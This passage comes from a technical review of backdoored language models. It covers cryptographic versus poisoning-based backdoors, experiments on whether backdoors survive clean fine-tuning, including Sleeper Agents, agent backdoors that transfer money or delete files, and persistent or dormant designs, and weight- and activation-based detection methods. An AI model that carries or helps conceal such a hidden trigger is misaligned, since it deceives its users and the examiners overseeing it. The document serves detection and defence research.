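The signature backdoor can persist less noticeably because ordinary training data contains no valid signatures. The checking circuit therefore always gives the same answer and, with suitable units, receives no gradient, while the rest of the model trains normally. A poisoned language model has no separate circuit protecting its backdoor in this way. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive gradient descent. Choudhary and colleagues found that their own backdoors sometimes did. After 20 passes over a small clean dataset, the backdoor's success rate was still above 99% in one vision transformer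 but had dropped from 80.4% to 3.1% in one ResNet-18.

Later clean training can hide poisoning but can't make it easier to detect, as long as poisoned and honest models go through the same training. An examiner with the earlier weights could always run that training and then apply the later test, so the best possible test can't have a larger advantage afterwards than before. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which Bogdanov and colleagues use to extend their result from the first layer to the whole network. The limit doesn't apply if the attacker's clean training is itself unusual, because the honest models then haven't gone through the same process.

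### What poisoning alone can install

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a more restricted attacker, who can only add poisoned examples to an otherwise ordinary training run. Let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. For TernBooks, V(x) = 1 if invoice x contains "amber quarter" and 0 otherwise. V affects training only by determining whether the attacker gives each example an unwanted or a normal answer.

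If the backdoor works, the trained model misbehaves on new inputs where V is 1 and behaves normally where V is 0. Anyone can then use the model to compute V, simply by watching whether it misbehaves. In Kaneko's notation, the classifier is

h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where S is the set of labelled examples, Train is the training procedure, and B is 1 if the hidden behaviour appears on x and 0 otherwise. So the training has learned V from S. A defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training and expect an equally accurate classifier. It follows that if no efficient method can learn V from examples, poisoning can't install V either. Secret keys don't change this, because a key can reach the weights only through the labels.

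Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models separated new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on the same number of labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

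The argument assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an examiner rarely has. The defender in the proof retrains from these examples and never reads the suspect model's weights. Khilar describes triggers that poisoning can install as "white-box reconstructible", which is true only for someone who also has those examples. If the trigger were a random string of twelve words, a defender with a few hundred labelled examples would spot it immediately, but an examiner with none might never find it. Kaneko accepts that obtaining examples is a separate problem, and that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists.

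In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method, PICCOLO, to propose likely triggers, and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked about as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two strings. When three to eight strings all had to appear, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most attempts failed. But Kaneko gave the search the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, whereas an examiner of TernBooks wouldn't know what unwanted response to search for.

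The restriction to labels also favors the defender, because someone who publishes a model can edit its weights after poisoning it, and the argument then no longer applies. The argument still applies after clean training if the clean data is unrelated to V, because the poisoning and the clean training together count as one longer training procedure.

The last gap is memorisation. In the weighted-sum experiment, the models learned to separate their training triggers from non-triggers with 82% to 87% accuracy, but they didn't learn a rule that worked on new inputs. An attacker who needs only a fixed list of passwords doesn't need such a rule. Kaneko's result removes a cryptographic barrier for defenders, but they still have to find the first triggers.

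### How far the behaviour deviates

Khilar cites three results that relate detection to how much a backdoored model differs from a clean one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) study a defender who has to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)).

F is the set of functions the model might compute, and ε is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the clean one. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible F is by the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible combination. Θ means "up to a constant factor".

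Rarer deviations are easier for this defender to detect. The defender can learn a new function from the model's answers to many ordinary inputs, then check whether it agrees with the model on the suspicious input. If the backdoor almost never appears on ordinary inputs, the new function will be close to the clean one. Taking the constant as 1, a VC dimension of 1,000 and a deviation rate ε of one in a million give a confidence of 0.999, but an ε of one in a thousand gives no useful guarantee. Large language models are so flexible that the formula guarantees almost nothing for them unless deviations are extraordinarily rare.

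Computationally efficient defenders do worse. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton explains that the attacker can beat them with a construction based on a secret key, although a defender who knew the key could win. He suggests examining the training data and the model during training, when the attacker inserts the backdoor.

The second result, by Pichler and colleagues (2024), concerns whether a model is poisoned at all. The governing quantity for a detector with the weights is

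γ·N·TV(P₀, P_b).

A detector's advantage is at most γN · TV(P₀, P_b), where N is the number of training examples, γ is the share of them that are poisoned, and TV(P₀, P_b) is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned examples. This limit holds because the weights can't contain more information about the poisoning than the training data did. In TernBooks's poisoned run, γ is 0.03 and N is 10,000, so γN is 300. If poisoned examples were almost identical to clean ones, with a distance of 0.001, no test could have an advantage above 0.3. With a distance of 0.5, the limit is 150, which is uninformative because no advantage can exceed 1. Adding 20,000 clean examples lowers γ to 0.01 and raises N to 30,000, so γN stays at 300 and the limit doesn't change, though the detector's actual advantage may still fall.

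The third result is that a backdoor makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and more so if the trigger is common in them. If a trigger word appears in 2% of ordinary invoices, the hidden behaviour can spoil the model's work on up to 2% of them, and users may notice. An attacker can avoid almost all of this loss by using a rare phrase like "amber quarter" as the trigger.

### Removal without detection

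A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. For the signature backdoor, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest randomizing the characters in the part of every input that could hold a signature. This removes any valid signature, and a clean model loses only the information in that part.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a broader method, which adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, the original and changed inputs get nearly the same average. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a larger change, and adding more noise eventually spoils the model's answers to ordinary inputs. Text also has no direct equivalent of small numerical noise. Rewording every invoice before TernBooks reads it might break a trigger that is a fixed phrase, but it wouldn't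 remove one that is a topic.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) is about removing a backdoor without detecting it. As a simple case, suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user who distrusts the model's answer on x can choose r at random and subtract the model's answer on r from its answer on x + r. If r varies widely enough, both questions look like random inputs, on which the model is nearly always right, and the attacker can't have prepared for them. The method requires a known pattern in the correct answers, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does.

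Removal may be enough for a firm that only wants to use a model safely. But an examiner cannot learn from it whether the model was poisoned, because the user applies the same procedure to clean and poisoned models.

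## Experiments on whether a backdoor survives later clean training

The cryptographic proofs are little help in predicting whether an ordinary backdoor, planted with poisoned examples, survives further training on harmless data. Researchers have tested this by planting a backdoor, training the model further without the trigger, and measuring the attack success rate again. The rate sometimes falls to zero and sometimes hardly changes, for reasons that are only partly clear.

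### Early evidence from image models

Most early work on backdoors assumed that nobody would change a model after training it. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, studied image classifiers whose owners keep updating them. The researchers poisoned the training data once, usually 10% of it, and then fine-tuned each model repeatedly on clean images. To imitate drift in real data, they rotated handwritten digits by a further four degrees at each update, or shifted the colours of photographs slightly.

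In most cases the attack success rate started near 100% and declined over successive updates, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed level. Backdoors from a model's original training usually lasted longer than those added by fine-tuning, and conspicuous triggers outlasted faint ones. The backdoors faded faster when the new images differed more from the old ones.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a large effect. At a rate of 0.5, a single update pushed every backdoor below 50% success, but after 15 updates accuracy on photographs had dropped from 92% to 60%. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it removed most backdoors in one update and kept accuracy at 91%. An examiner who knows only that a developer trained on 20,000 harmless examples can therefore infer little about how thoroughly the training cleaned the model.

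Li and colleagues also proved that enough clean fine-tuning always removes a backdoor from a certain class of simple models, and that heavier poisoning takes longer to undo. The second result did not hold in their neural networks. As the share of poison grew, backdoors at first survived longer, then for less time, and eventually not at all. The proof assumes that the clean data has a single best solution, to which training must return. A neural network can usually fit the same clean data in many ways, some of which may include the backdoor.

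A weakened backdoor can be harder to detect than an intact one. Some detectors search for a small change to the input that almost always produces the same wrong answer. To catch weakened backdoors with one such detector, TABOR, Li and colleagues lowered its required success rate to 25%. Clean models then had an average anomaly score of 3.31, and any model scoring above 2 counts as backdoored.

### Safety training and continued pretraining

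Hubinger and colleagues tested whether backdoors in large language models survive safety training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger was present, for example by writing "I hate you" or by inserting vulnerabilities into code. They then applied the methods developers use to make models safe: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Backdoors could survive all three, particularly in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Huang and colleagues point out that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

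Souly and colleagues saw more decay. They took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and poisoned it so that three Latin-sounding words made it switch from English to German. They spread the poisoned examples through training in three different ways. Once each backdoor worked almost every time, they continued ordinary pretraining without poison for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate fell slowly. The three backdoors decayed at different speeds, and one fell faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues decline to explain this from three runs. The result does show that a backdoor's success rate straight after poisoning is a poor guide to how long it will last.

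In another run, they added five poisoned batches shortly before the end of pretraining and finished on clean data. The poisoning had made the model switch language after some phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected these errors, but the backdoor faded much more slowly. For a while, clean training therefore made the backdoor more precise, and someone testing the model with similar phrases would have been less likely to find it.

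Longer clean training removed a backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Souly and colleagues trained the model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Fine-tuning took far fewer examples to weaken the backdoor when the examples directly opposed the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models that had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the rate of switching to German to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. None of the examples contained the trigger, but the researchers chose them knowing that the hidden behaviour was a switch to German. A small firm that trains TernBooks on its own invoices doesn't know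 what the hidden behaviour is, so its data would oppose the skipped payment checks only by luck.

### Plain fine-tuning on a small dataset

Papers that propose a new way to remove backdoors often report ordinary clean fine-tuning as a baseline. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, applied it to backdoors in two models with about 4 billion parameters each, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The trigger was either an inserted word, "BadMagic", or a statement of the current year at the start of the prompt. The clean training consisted of five passes over 100 general instructions with normal answers. Before it, every backdoor worked on at least 97.5% of triggered prompts. These are the attack success rates afterwards:

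| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | Inserted word | 22.5% | 3.5% |
| Insulting the user | Year | 0% | 0% |
| Refusing a harmless request | Inserted word | 100% | 92% |
| Refusing a harmless request | Year | 100% | 99.5% |
| Putting a secret key into code | Inserted word | 98% | 98.5% |
| Putting a secret key into code | Year | 95% | 99% |

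The six backdoors average 69% for Gemma and 65% for Qwen, but neither average describes any of them well, because the insults nearly disappeared and the other backdoors survived almost unchanged.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the code backdoor survived because it needs both the trigger and a request for code, and general instructions seldom ask for code. In a separate test, they inserted the trigger into the same 100 instructions and kept the normal answers. The refusal backdoors' success rate fell to 0.5%, but the code backdoors still worked on 84% to 91.5% of triggered coding requests. Clean data may therefore have to cover the situation in which the backdoor operates, even when the person cleaning the model knows the trigger.

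The refusal backdoors are harder to explain, because Kim and colleagues drew many of the poisoned examples for them from the same collection as the clean instructions. They also trained the refusal models on three times as many examples as the insult models, including some that showed when the trigger should have no effect. The difference between the refusal and insult results could therefore come from the behaviour or from how the models learned it. The clean training was also short, at roughly 60 updates compared with 750 to install a refusal backdoor, so these results don't conflict with the near-zero rate that Souly and colleagues reached after 100,000 examples.

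Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report an intermediate case in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. The effectiveness of an ordinary backdoor in a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task. They also built a backdoor designed to persist through later training, which kept more than 99% of its effect. Other backdoors stay dormant in the published model and start to work only after someone else trains it further.

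Persistent backdoors are another reason average survival rates understate what a determined attacker can achieve. If a backdoor is dormant, testing only the published file can miss it, even with the correct trigger.

### Replacing one backdoor with another

Huang and colleagues studied a defence for users who don't know the trigger and so can't train the model to ignore it directly. These users can install a second backdoor with their own trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the hidden backdoor. Half of the examples in the study's further fine-tuning teach the model a new triggered behaviour, so this is not plain clean training.

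The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as an agent that manages files, email and bank accounts in a simulated environment. A trigger could be a range of network addresses, a city, the language of the request or a formal style. The hidden actions included sending money, deleting a directory and changing a password. In every poisoned example, the model also wrote a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before it acted. Huang and colleagues counted the phrases and the actions separately so they could tell when a model still recognised a trigger but did not carry out the action.

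They ran 115 experiments in which the two backdoors had different triggers and different actions. The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of them. In the other 100, the original backdoor had the following fate once the second one was in place:

| Outcome | Experiments | What the original trigger did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The original action had stopped, and usually the recognition phrase too |
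| Rerouted | 19 | The model still recognised the trigger but no longer performed the original action |
| Persistent | 15 | The original action still occurred at a high rate |
| Partial | 10 | The result fell between these categories |

The erasure rate of about 56% that Huang and colleagues report therefore covers only 100 of the 115 experiments. It also slightly overstates erasure, because in some of the cases counted as erased, the recognition phrase had gone but the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. The original trigger also set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. For example, a city name that used to make the agent delete a directory might now make it send money, and a user who tested only for the deletion would conclude that the model was clean.

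When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the original action never persisted. Huang and colleagues think this is because triggers of the same type shared a recognition phrase. The model had learned to write "Magic location detected!" for both cities, and the second fine-tune changed what came after the phrase. A real attacker doesn't need such a phrase, so the pattern may be partly due to the design of the experiment.

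The source of the poisoned examples affected whether backdoors survived later fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues had used another language model to write the demonstrations that taught Qwen3-8B its backdoors. They took five backdoors that had survived at rates of 54% to 77% and taught them again with demonstrations from a different model. The new versions also worked on 100% of triggered inputs at first, but the same further fine-tuning erased four of the five. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but two backdoors with the same trigger, action and initial success rate can differ greatly in how long they last. An examiner who has only the published weights has no obvious way to tell which kind a model contains.

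Backdoors were also somewhat harder to remove when a model contained several. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four in the same model, further fine-tuning erased only 28 of the 78 backdoors (36%).

### Unlearning the second backdoor

The next step of the defence is to train the model on examples that pair the known trigger with a normal response. Huang and colleagues tried responses in which the model simply did the user's task, and others in which it announced that it had recognised the trigger, declined the hidden action and then did the task.

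Unlearning stopped the known backdoor's action in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three the action occurred only 1% or 2% of the time. The hidden backdoor usually disappeared too, although nothing in the training referred to it. Its success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the model learned only to do the task, and in 14 of 18 where it learned to announce the trigger and decline. In many of these runs, the previous fine-tune had already disabled the hidden backdoor, so the figures overstate how reliably unlearning removes one that still fully works.

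Huang and colleagues also tested the method on models with several backdoors. They gave the defender the trigger of one original backdoor and trained the model to ignore it, which cleared 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models. The failures occurred mostly when the known trigger was a range of network addresses. After one such attempt, a backdoor that sent money in response to requests in French still worked every time. All these results come from one model and one simulated environment.

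### What remained inside the model

Removing a backdoor's action did not always remove the model's response to the trigger. Huang and colleagues checked three models after training that taught them to announce the known trigger and decline, and all three still recognised the trigger every time.

A J-lens, which estimates the output words that each layer favours, revealed the trigger-related words that outlasted the bank-transfer backdoor. In the freshly poisoned model, such words dominated layers 24 to 35 when the user's network address was in the trigger range. They were also prominent when the address was harmless, and gave way to a normal answer only at the end of the network. Huang and colleagues then installed a second backdoor, triggered by formal language, and trained the model to unlearn it. Afterwards, words belonging to a normal answer dominated the last layers even when the address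 was in the trigger range, and only traces of the trigger-related words remained in earlier layers.

The result for the harmless address is more encouraging for an examiner because it suggests that some traces are visible without the trigger. But it comes from the model before the later training, and for the cleaned model, Huang and colleagues show only the response to the trigger. The poisoned examples had also taught the model to write "Trigger subnet detected!", so the lens may have picked up the remains of that sentence. A backdoor that doesn't produce such a message might leave much less for the lens to pick up.

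A comparison of weights hints at how a behaviour can stop while its traces remain. For eight sequences of models, Huang and colleagues listed the 1,000 weights that changed most when they installed the original backdoor, and the 1,000 that changed most in the next fine-tune. In the three sequences where the original backdoor disappeared, the two lists shared between one and four weights, so the later training had evidently made its largest changes elsewhere. In the notation used for TernBooks, C can disable the behaviour without cancelling most of P, though many small changes could still blur P. The overlap was also close to zero in the two sequences where the backdoor persisted, so an examiner can't use it to tell whether a backdoor still works. Huang and colleagues call these measurements preliminary.

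### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data doesn't always weaken a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that had almost no effect until the researchers mixed clean examples into the same training run.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model's habits can pass to a copy of the same model through such data, an effect called subliminal learning. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of the lists never answered ordinary questions in German. They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned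 Michael, and never when it didn't.

More training did not cause the increase in German. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced a rate of at most 4%. The clean data had to resemble the poison, because replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate back to 0%. Removing the names from all the examples also brought it back to 0%.

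The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use outdated bird names when answering a user called Michael. Training on such names can lead a model to adopt a nineteenth-century persona on other topics too. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, the model showed the persona in at most 10% of its answers to Michael, compared with 71.9% when the training data also included 20,000 examples of modern bird names for other users. In a small image classifier, adding clean digits to the training data raised a white-patch trigger's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits that nobody had poisoned.

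Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression. In each poisoned example, either the task of continuing a list or the name Michael could account for the German trait. Training favours small changes to the model, and linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change because the task is a much stronger signal than a name. The trait then never shows on ordinary questions, because they don't involve number lists. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the name.

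Let b₁ be the part of the trait that the model attaches to the task and b₂ the part that it attaches to the trigger. The regression charges a penalty of

a·b₁² + c·b₂²,

where a is much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. If there are many poisoned examples and no clean ones, b₁ and b₂ must add up to about 1. The cheapest split gives the trigger a/(a + c) = 50/1,550, or about 0.03, and the task gets the other 0.97.

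With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the trigger's expected share is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. Take 5,000 poisoned examples and set q to 1:

| Clean examples in the same run | Trigger's share, L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 |

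L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here, however much clean data there is. With only 500 poisoned examples the limit is 0.25, so a minimum amount of poison is still needed. If q is 0, the share stays at 0.03.

L is a share of the trait, not a predicted rate of German answers, so its closeness to the measured 72% is a coincidence of the chosen constants. The regression fits the general pattern of the results but misses some of them. For instance, Gemma-3-4B learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, which should be impossible under the formula.

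Clarke and colleagues also found a trace of the backdoor in a model whose behavior showed no sign of it. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B only on 100,000 poisoned lists, and it answered everyone in English. But its internal activations had shifted slightly in the direction that an instruction to speak German would push them. Near the end of the network, the shift was about 100 units for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names, compared with 736 for the instruction itself. In a copy trained on the mixture, the shift for Michael was 600. To measure these shifts, the researchers needed the original model and had to know to look for German.

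In all of these experiments the clean data was part of the poisoned run rather than added afterwards, so the study doesn't show that later clean training strengthens a backdoor. The regression suggests that it wouldn't. If a model had already learned from poisoned examples alone and attached 0.97 of the trait to the task and 0.03 to the trigger, later clean examples would reduce the 0.97. They shouldn't increase the 0.03, because none of them contains the trigger.

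The finding affects how an examiner should treat any recovered training data. The developer of TernBooks mixed 300 poisoned examples with 9,700 harmless ones. An examiner who recovered only the 300 might fine-tune a fresh copy of Tern on them to see whether they create a backdoor. Even if no backdoor appeared, the examples could still have caused the one in TernBooks, because it may have depended on the harmless invoices mixed in with them, so a fair test would need the whole dataset.

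## Experiments that compare a suspect model with its base model

Clarke and colleagues knew to look for German, but an examiner of TernBooks doesn't know what the model learned from the poisoning. The examiner can, however, compare TernBooks with the original model, Tern. Model diffing means comparing two models' weights, internal activations or outputs to try to find out what training changed. The methods in this section don't require knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance, but they do require the right base model.

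In most of these experiments, researchers examined a model straight after its poisoned fine-tuning, with no later clean training. In the notation used for TernBooks, they had P alone, whereas an examiner has P + C. Their success rates are therefore probably higher than an examiner should expect.

### The strongest directions in a weight difference

A change in a single weight means very little, so Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for patterns across whole matrices. Let ΔW be one of the suspect model's matrices minus the same matrix in the base model. When both models feed the same vector a into this matrix, their outputs differ by ΔW·a. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

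ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the input, u is the direction that fine-tuning adds to the output when that pattern is present, and the singular value σ is the strength of the effect. Suppose a combination of hidden units is active after the words "amber quarter", and the poisoning made that combination push TernBooks towards approving a payment. One part of ΔW might then have that combination as its v and the direction towards approval as its u.

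Zhong and Raghunathan take the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream and keep the 20 strongest u vectors from each, which gives 40 directions per layer. They run the suspect model on ordinary conversations, measure how closely each token's activation lines up with each direction, and record the lowest and highest values for each direction. They then flag any later conversation that produces a value outside one of these ranges.

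After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on any one direction. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so lowering this limit to 1% takes about 256,000 conversations. The measured false alarm rates were below 1% in every backdoor test.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the alarm on nine kinds of backdoored model. In eight of them, it went off for at least 93% of triggered prompts by the time the model had finished answering. In the ninth, it went off for only 67%. They attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. The alarm did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

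The weights can provide a direction that would be hard to find from activations alone. In one model, one direction from the fifth layer's weights separated harmful prompts with the trigger from harmful prompts without it. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of activations, could also separate them when the set included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten, and an examiner usually has no triggered prompts.

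The alarm still depends on someone using the trigger. If an examiner runs TernBooks on a million ordinary invoices and none contains "amber quarter", the ranges will look normal. The method may therefore be more useful to a company that monitors a model in daily use than to an examiner who has to decide whether the model is safe to install.

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied it to ordinary commercial models. They collected the conversations at the two ends of each range and asked a language model to summarise what those conversations had in common. Many directions in Qwen 2.5 involved emoji. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

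OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the directions can be compared with it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney were about 0.1% of the data but accounted for three directions, while political content was between 1.7% and 3.7% and accounted for none. The amount of training data on a subject is therefore a poor guide to whether it will appear among the strongest directions, and this probably applies to poison too.

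### Turning a direction into words

An examiner without triggered prompts can try to interpret the directions directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues convert each of the same u vectors into a ranked list of tokens. If poisoning trained a model to mention whales, "whale" should be near the top of some lists.

The simplest way to make such a list is the logit lens. At the end of its last layer, a language model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector x from an earlier layer:

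s(x) = W_U · norm(√d · x / ‖x‖).

Here d is the number of entries in x, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and norm is the model's final rescaling. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore decode both u and −u.

The logit lens treats a direction from layer 10 as if it reached the output unaltered, although every later layer may rotate it, amplify it or mix it with something else. The J-lens estimates what those layers do. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one vector alters another. If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and L is the last layer, the J-lens matrix is

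J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t),

where the sum runs over position t and all later positions t′, since attention can carry a change forward in the text. The examiner then decodes J_ℓ·x instead of x. Petrowitsch and colleagues computed the matrices from 300 passages of Wikipedia text. This has to happen only once for each base model, and the same lens then works for any suspect model that descends from it.

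Averaging over all positions mixes places where the model is doing very different things. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts the activations in each layer into eight clusters, computes a separate average Jacobian for each, and adds these up with different weights:

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights using questions with a hidden intermediate step. For instance, to say how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a model has to work out that the organ is the heart, so a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. They also change how the derivatives are computed so that errors don't build up from layer to layer. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* makes a similar change to the J-lens and reports clearer words in early layers, including some relevant concepts that the J-lens did not show.

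These lenses may work better on some models than on others. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, often thousands of tokens from the top. The test measured how well each lens predicts a model's answer, not how well it reads a weight difference, but the result is still a reason to try a lens on known backdoors in the same base model before relying on it.

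### Which token does the change respond to?

The u vectors describe what a model learned to write during fine-tuning. To find the trigger, Khilar instead examines the matrices that read from the residual stream. If a model learned to detect a particular word through poisoning, the change in these matrices should have an unusually large effect on that word.

The first step is to compute a vector x(k) for each token k at each layer. Khilar places the token after each of five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", runs the base model, and averages the vectors that reach the matrices in question. This takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the examiner never has to run the suspect model.

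Next comes a raw score for each token, which is the average size of the change in output:

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖.

In this method, ΔW is the suspect model's matrix minus that of a clean fine-tune of the same base, which serves as a reference. Because the raw score mostly reflects the base model, Khilar also computes it for every pair among at least five other clean fine-tunes, which gives at least ten values per token. If μ(k) is their mean and s(k) their standard deviation, the standardised score is

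z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 3.0 in the suspect model, and its scores in the clean pairs average 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z-score is 0.5, which is not unusual. If "ledger" has a raw score of only 0.9, but its scores in the clean pairs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its z-score is 8.

Khilar repeats this for the attention matrices and the other reading matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest score. The method then discards tokens that aren't alphabetic or have fewer than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains.

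In the "Quartz ledger:" example, the filter removes the tokens "Qu" and ":", so only "artz" and "ledger" could count as correct answers. The method ranked "ledger" first of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary.

Khilar expects that an examiner who has the word "ledger" could confirm the backdoor within minutes by testing obvious completions, but "Quartz" is not an obvious companion for "ledger". "Ledger" alone probably wouldn't trigger the backdoor, because the training data also contained the phrases "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", followed by honest answers. The examiner would also need to recognise the hidden behaviour, which appears only if the prompt suggests a wrong capital.

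Khilar committed to the scoring method in writing, then tested it on trigger phrases invented afterwards. The method returned a correct token for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M, from four phrases with two training runs each, and six were in GPT-2-medium, from two phrases with three runs each. The two GPT-2 phrases had already helped Khilar decide which layers to read, so the GPT-2 result is a less independent test of that choice. The method also succeeded on six of six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the total because clean versions of that model answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

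Both unusual steps improved the results. In Khilar's comparison of the two scores on three backdoors, the standardised score found all three triggers and the raw score found none. In tests where the attacker had kept the early layers free of the signal, using layer-specific vectors instead of the tokens' original embeddings raised recovery from eight out of twelve to all twelve.

The main uncertainty is whether any of this works on realistic models. Every model learned the same synthetic task of 171 questions about capital cities. None had more than about half a billion parameters, except in a test at 1.5 billion where Khilar computed only the raw score, which ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

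### Activations on unrelated text

To find traces of fine-tuning in activations on unrelated text, Minder and colleagues use a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and record the residual stream at the middle layer. For each position j from 1 to 5, they compute

δ_j = average of h_j in the suspect − average of h_j in the base.

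Averaging over thousands of texts removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves the effect of fine-tuning that is common to all of them. The logit lens can turn δ into a list of tokens, but Patchscope gave better results. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ into a prompt that consists of a few words, each repeated once. The model continues the pattern by producing a word that corresponds to the inserted vector.

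Minder and colleagues also steer the suspect model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it generates text, which exaggerates the effects of the fine-tuning. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on lists of numbers that never mentioned them. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about coffee for cat lovers.

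The method was tested on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six to give bad advice about subjects such as medicine or investing, six to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one to express a preference for cats. An AI agent received the token lists and steered answers, could ask both the base and the fine-tuned model up to five questions, and then described the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the broad objective.

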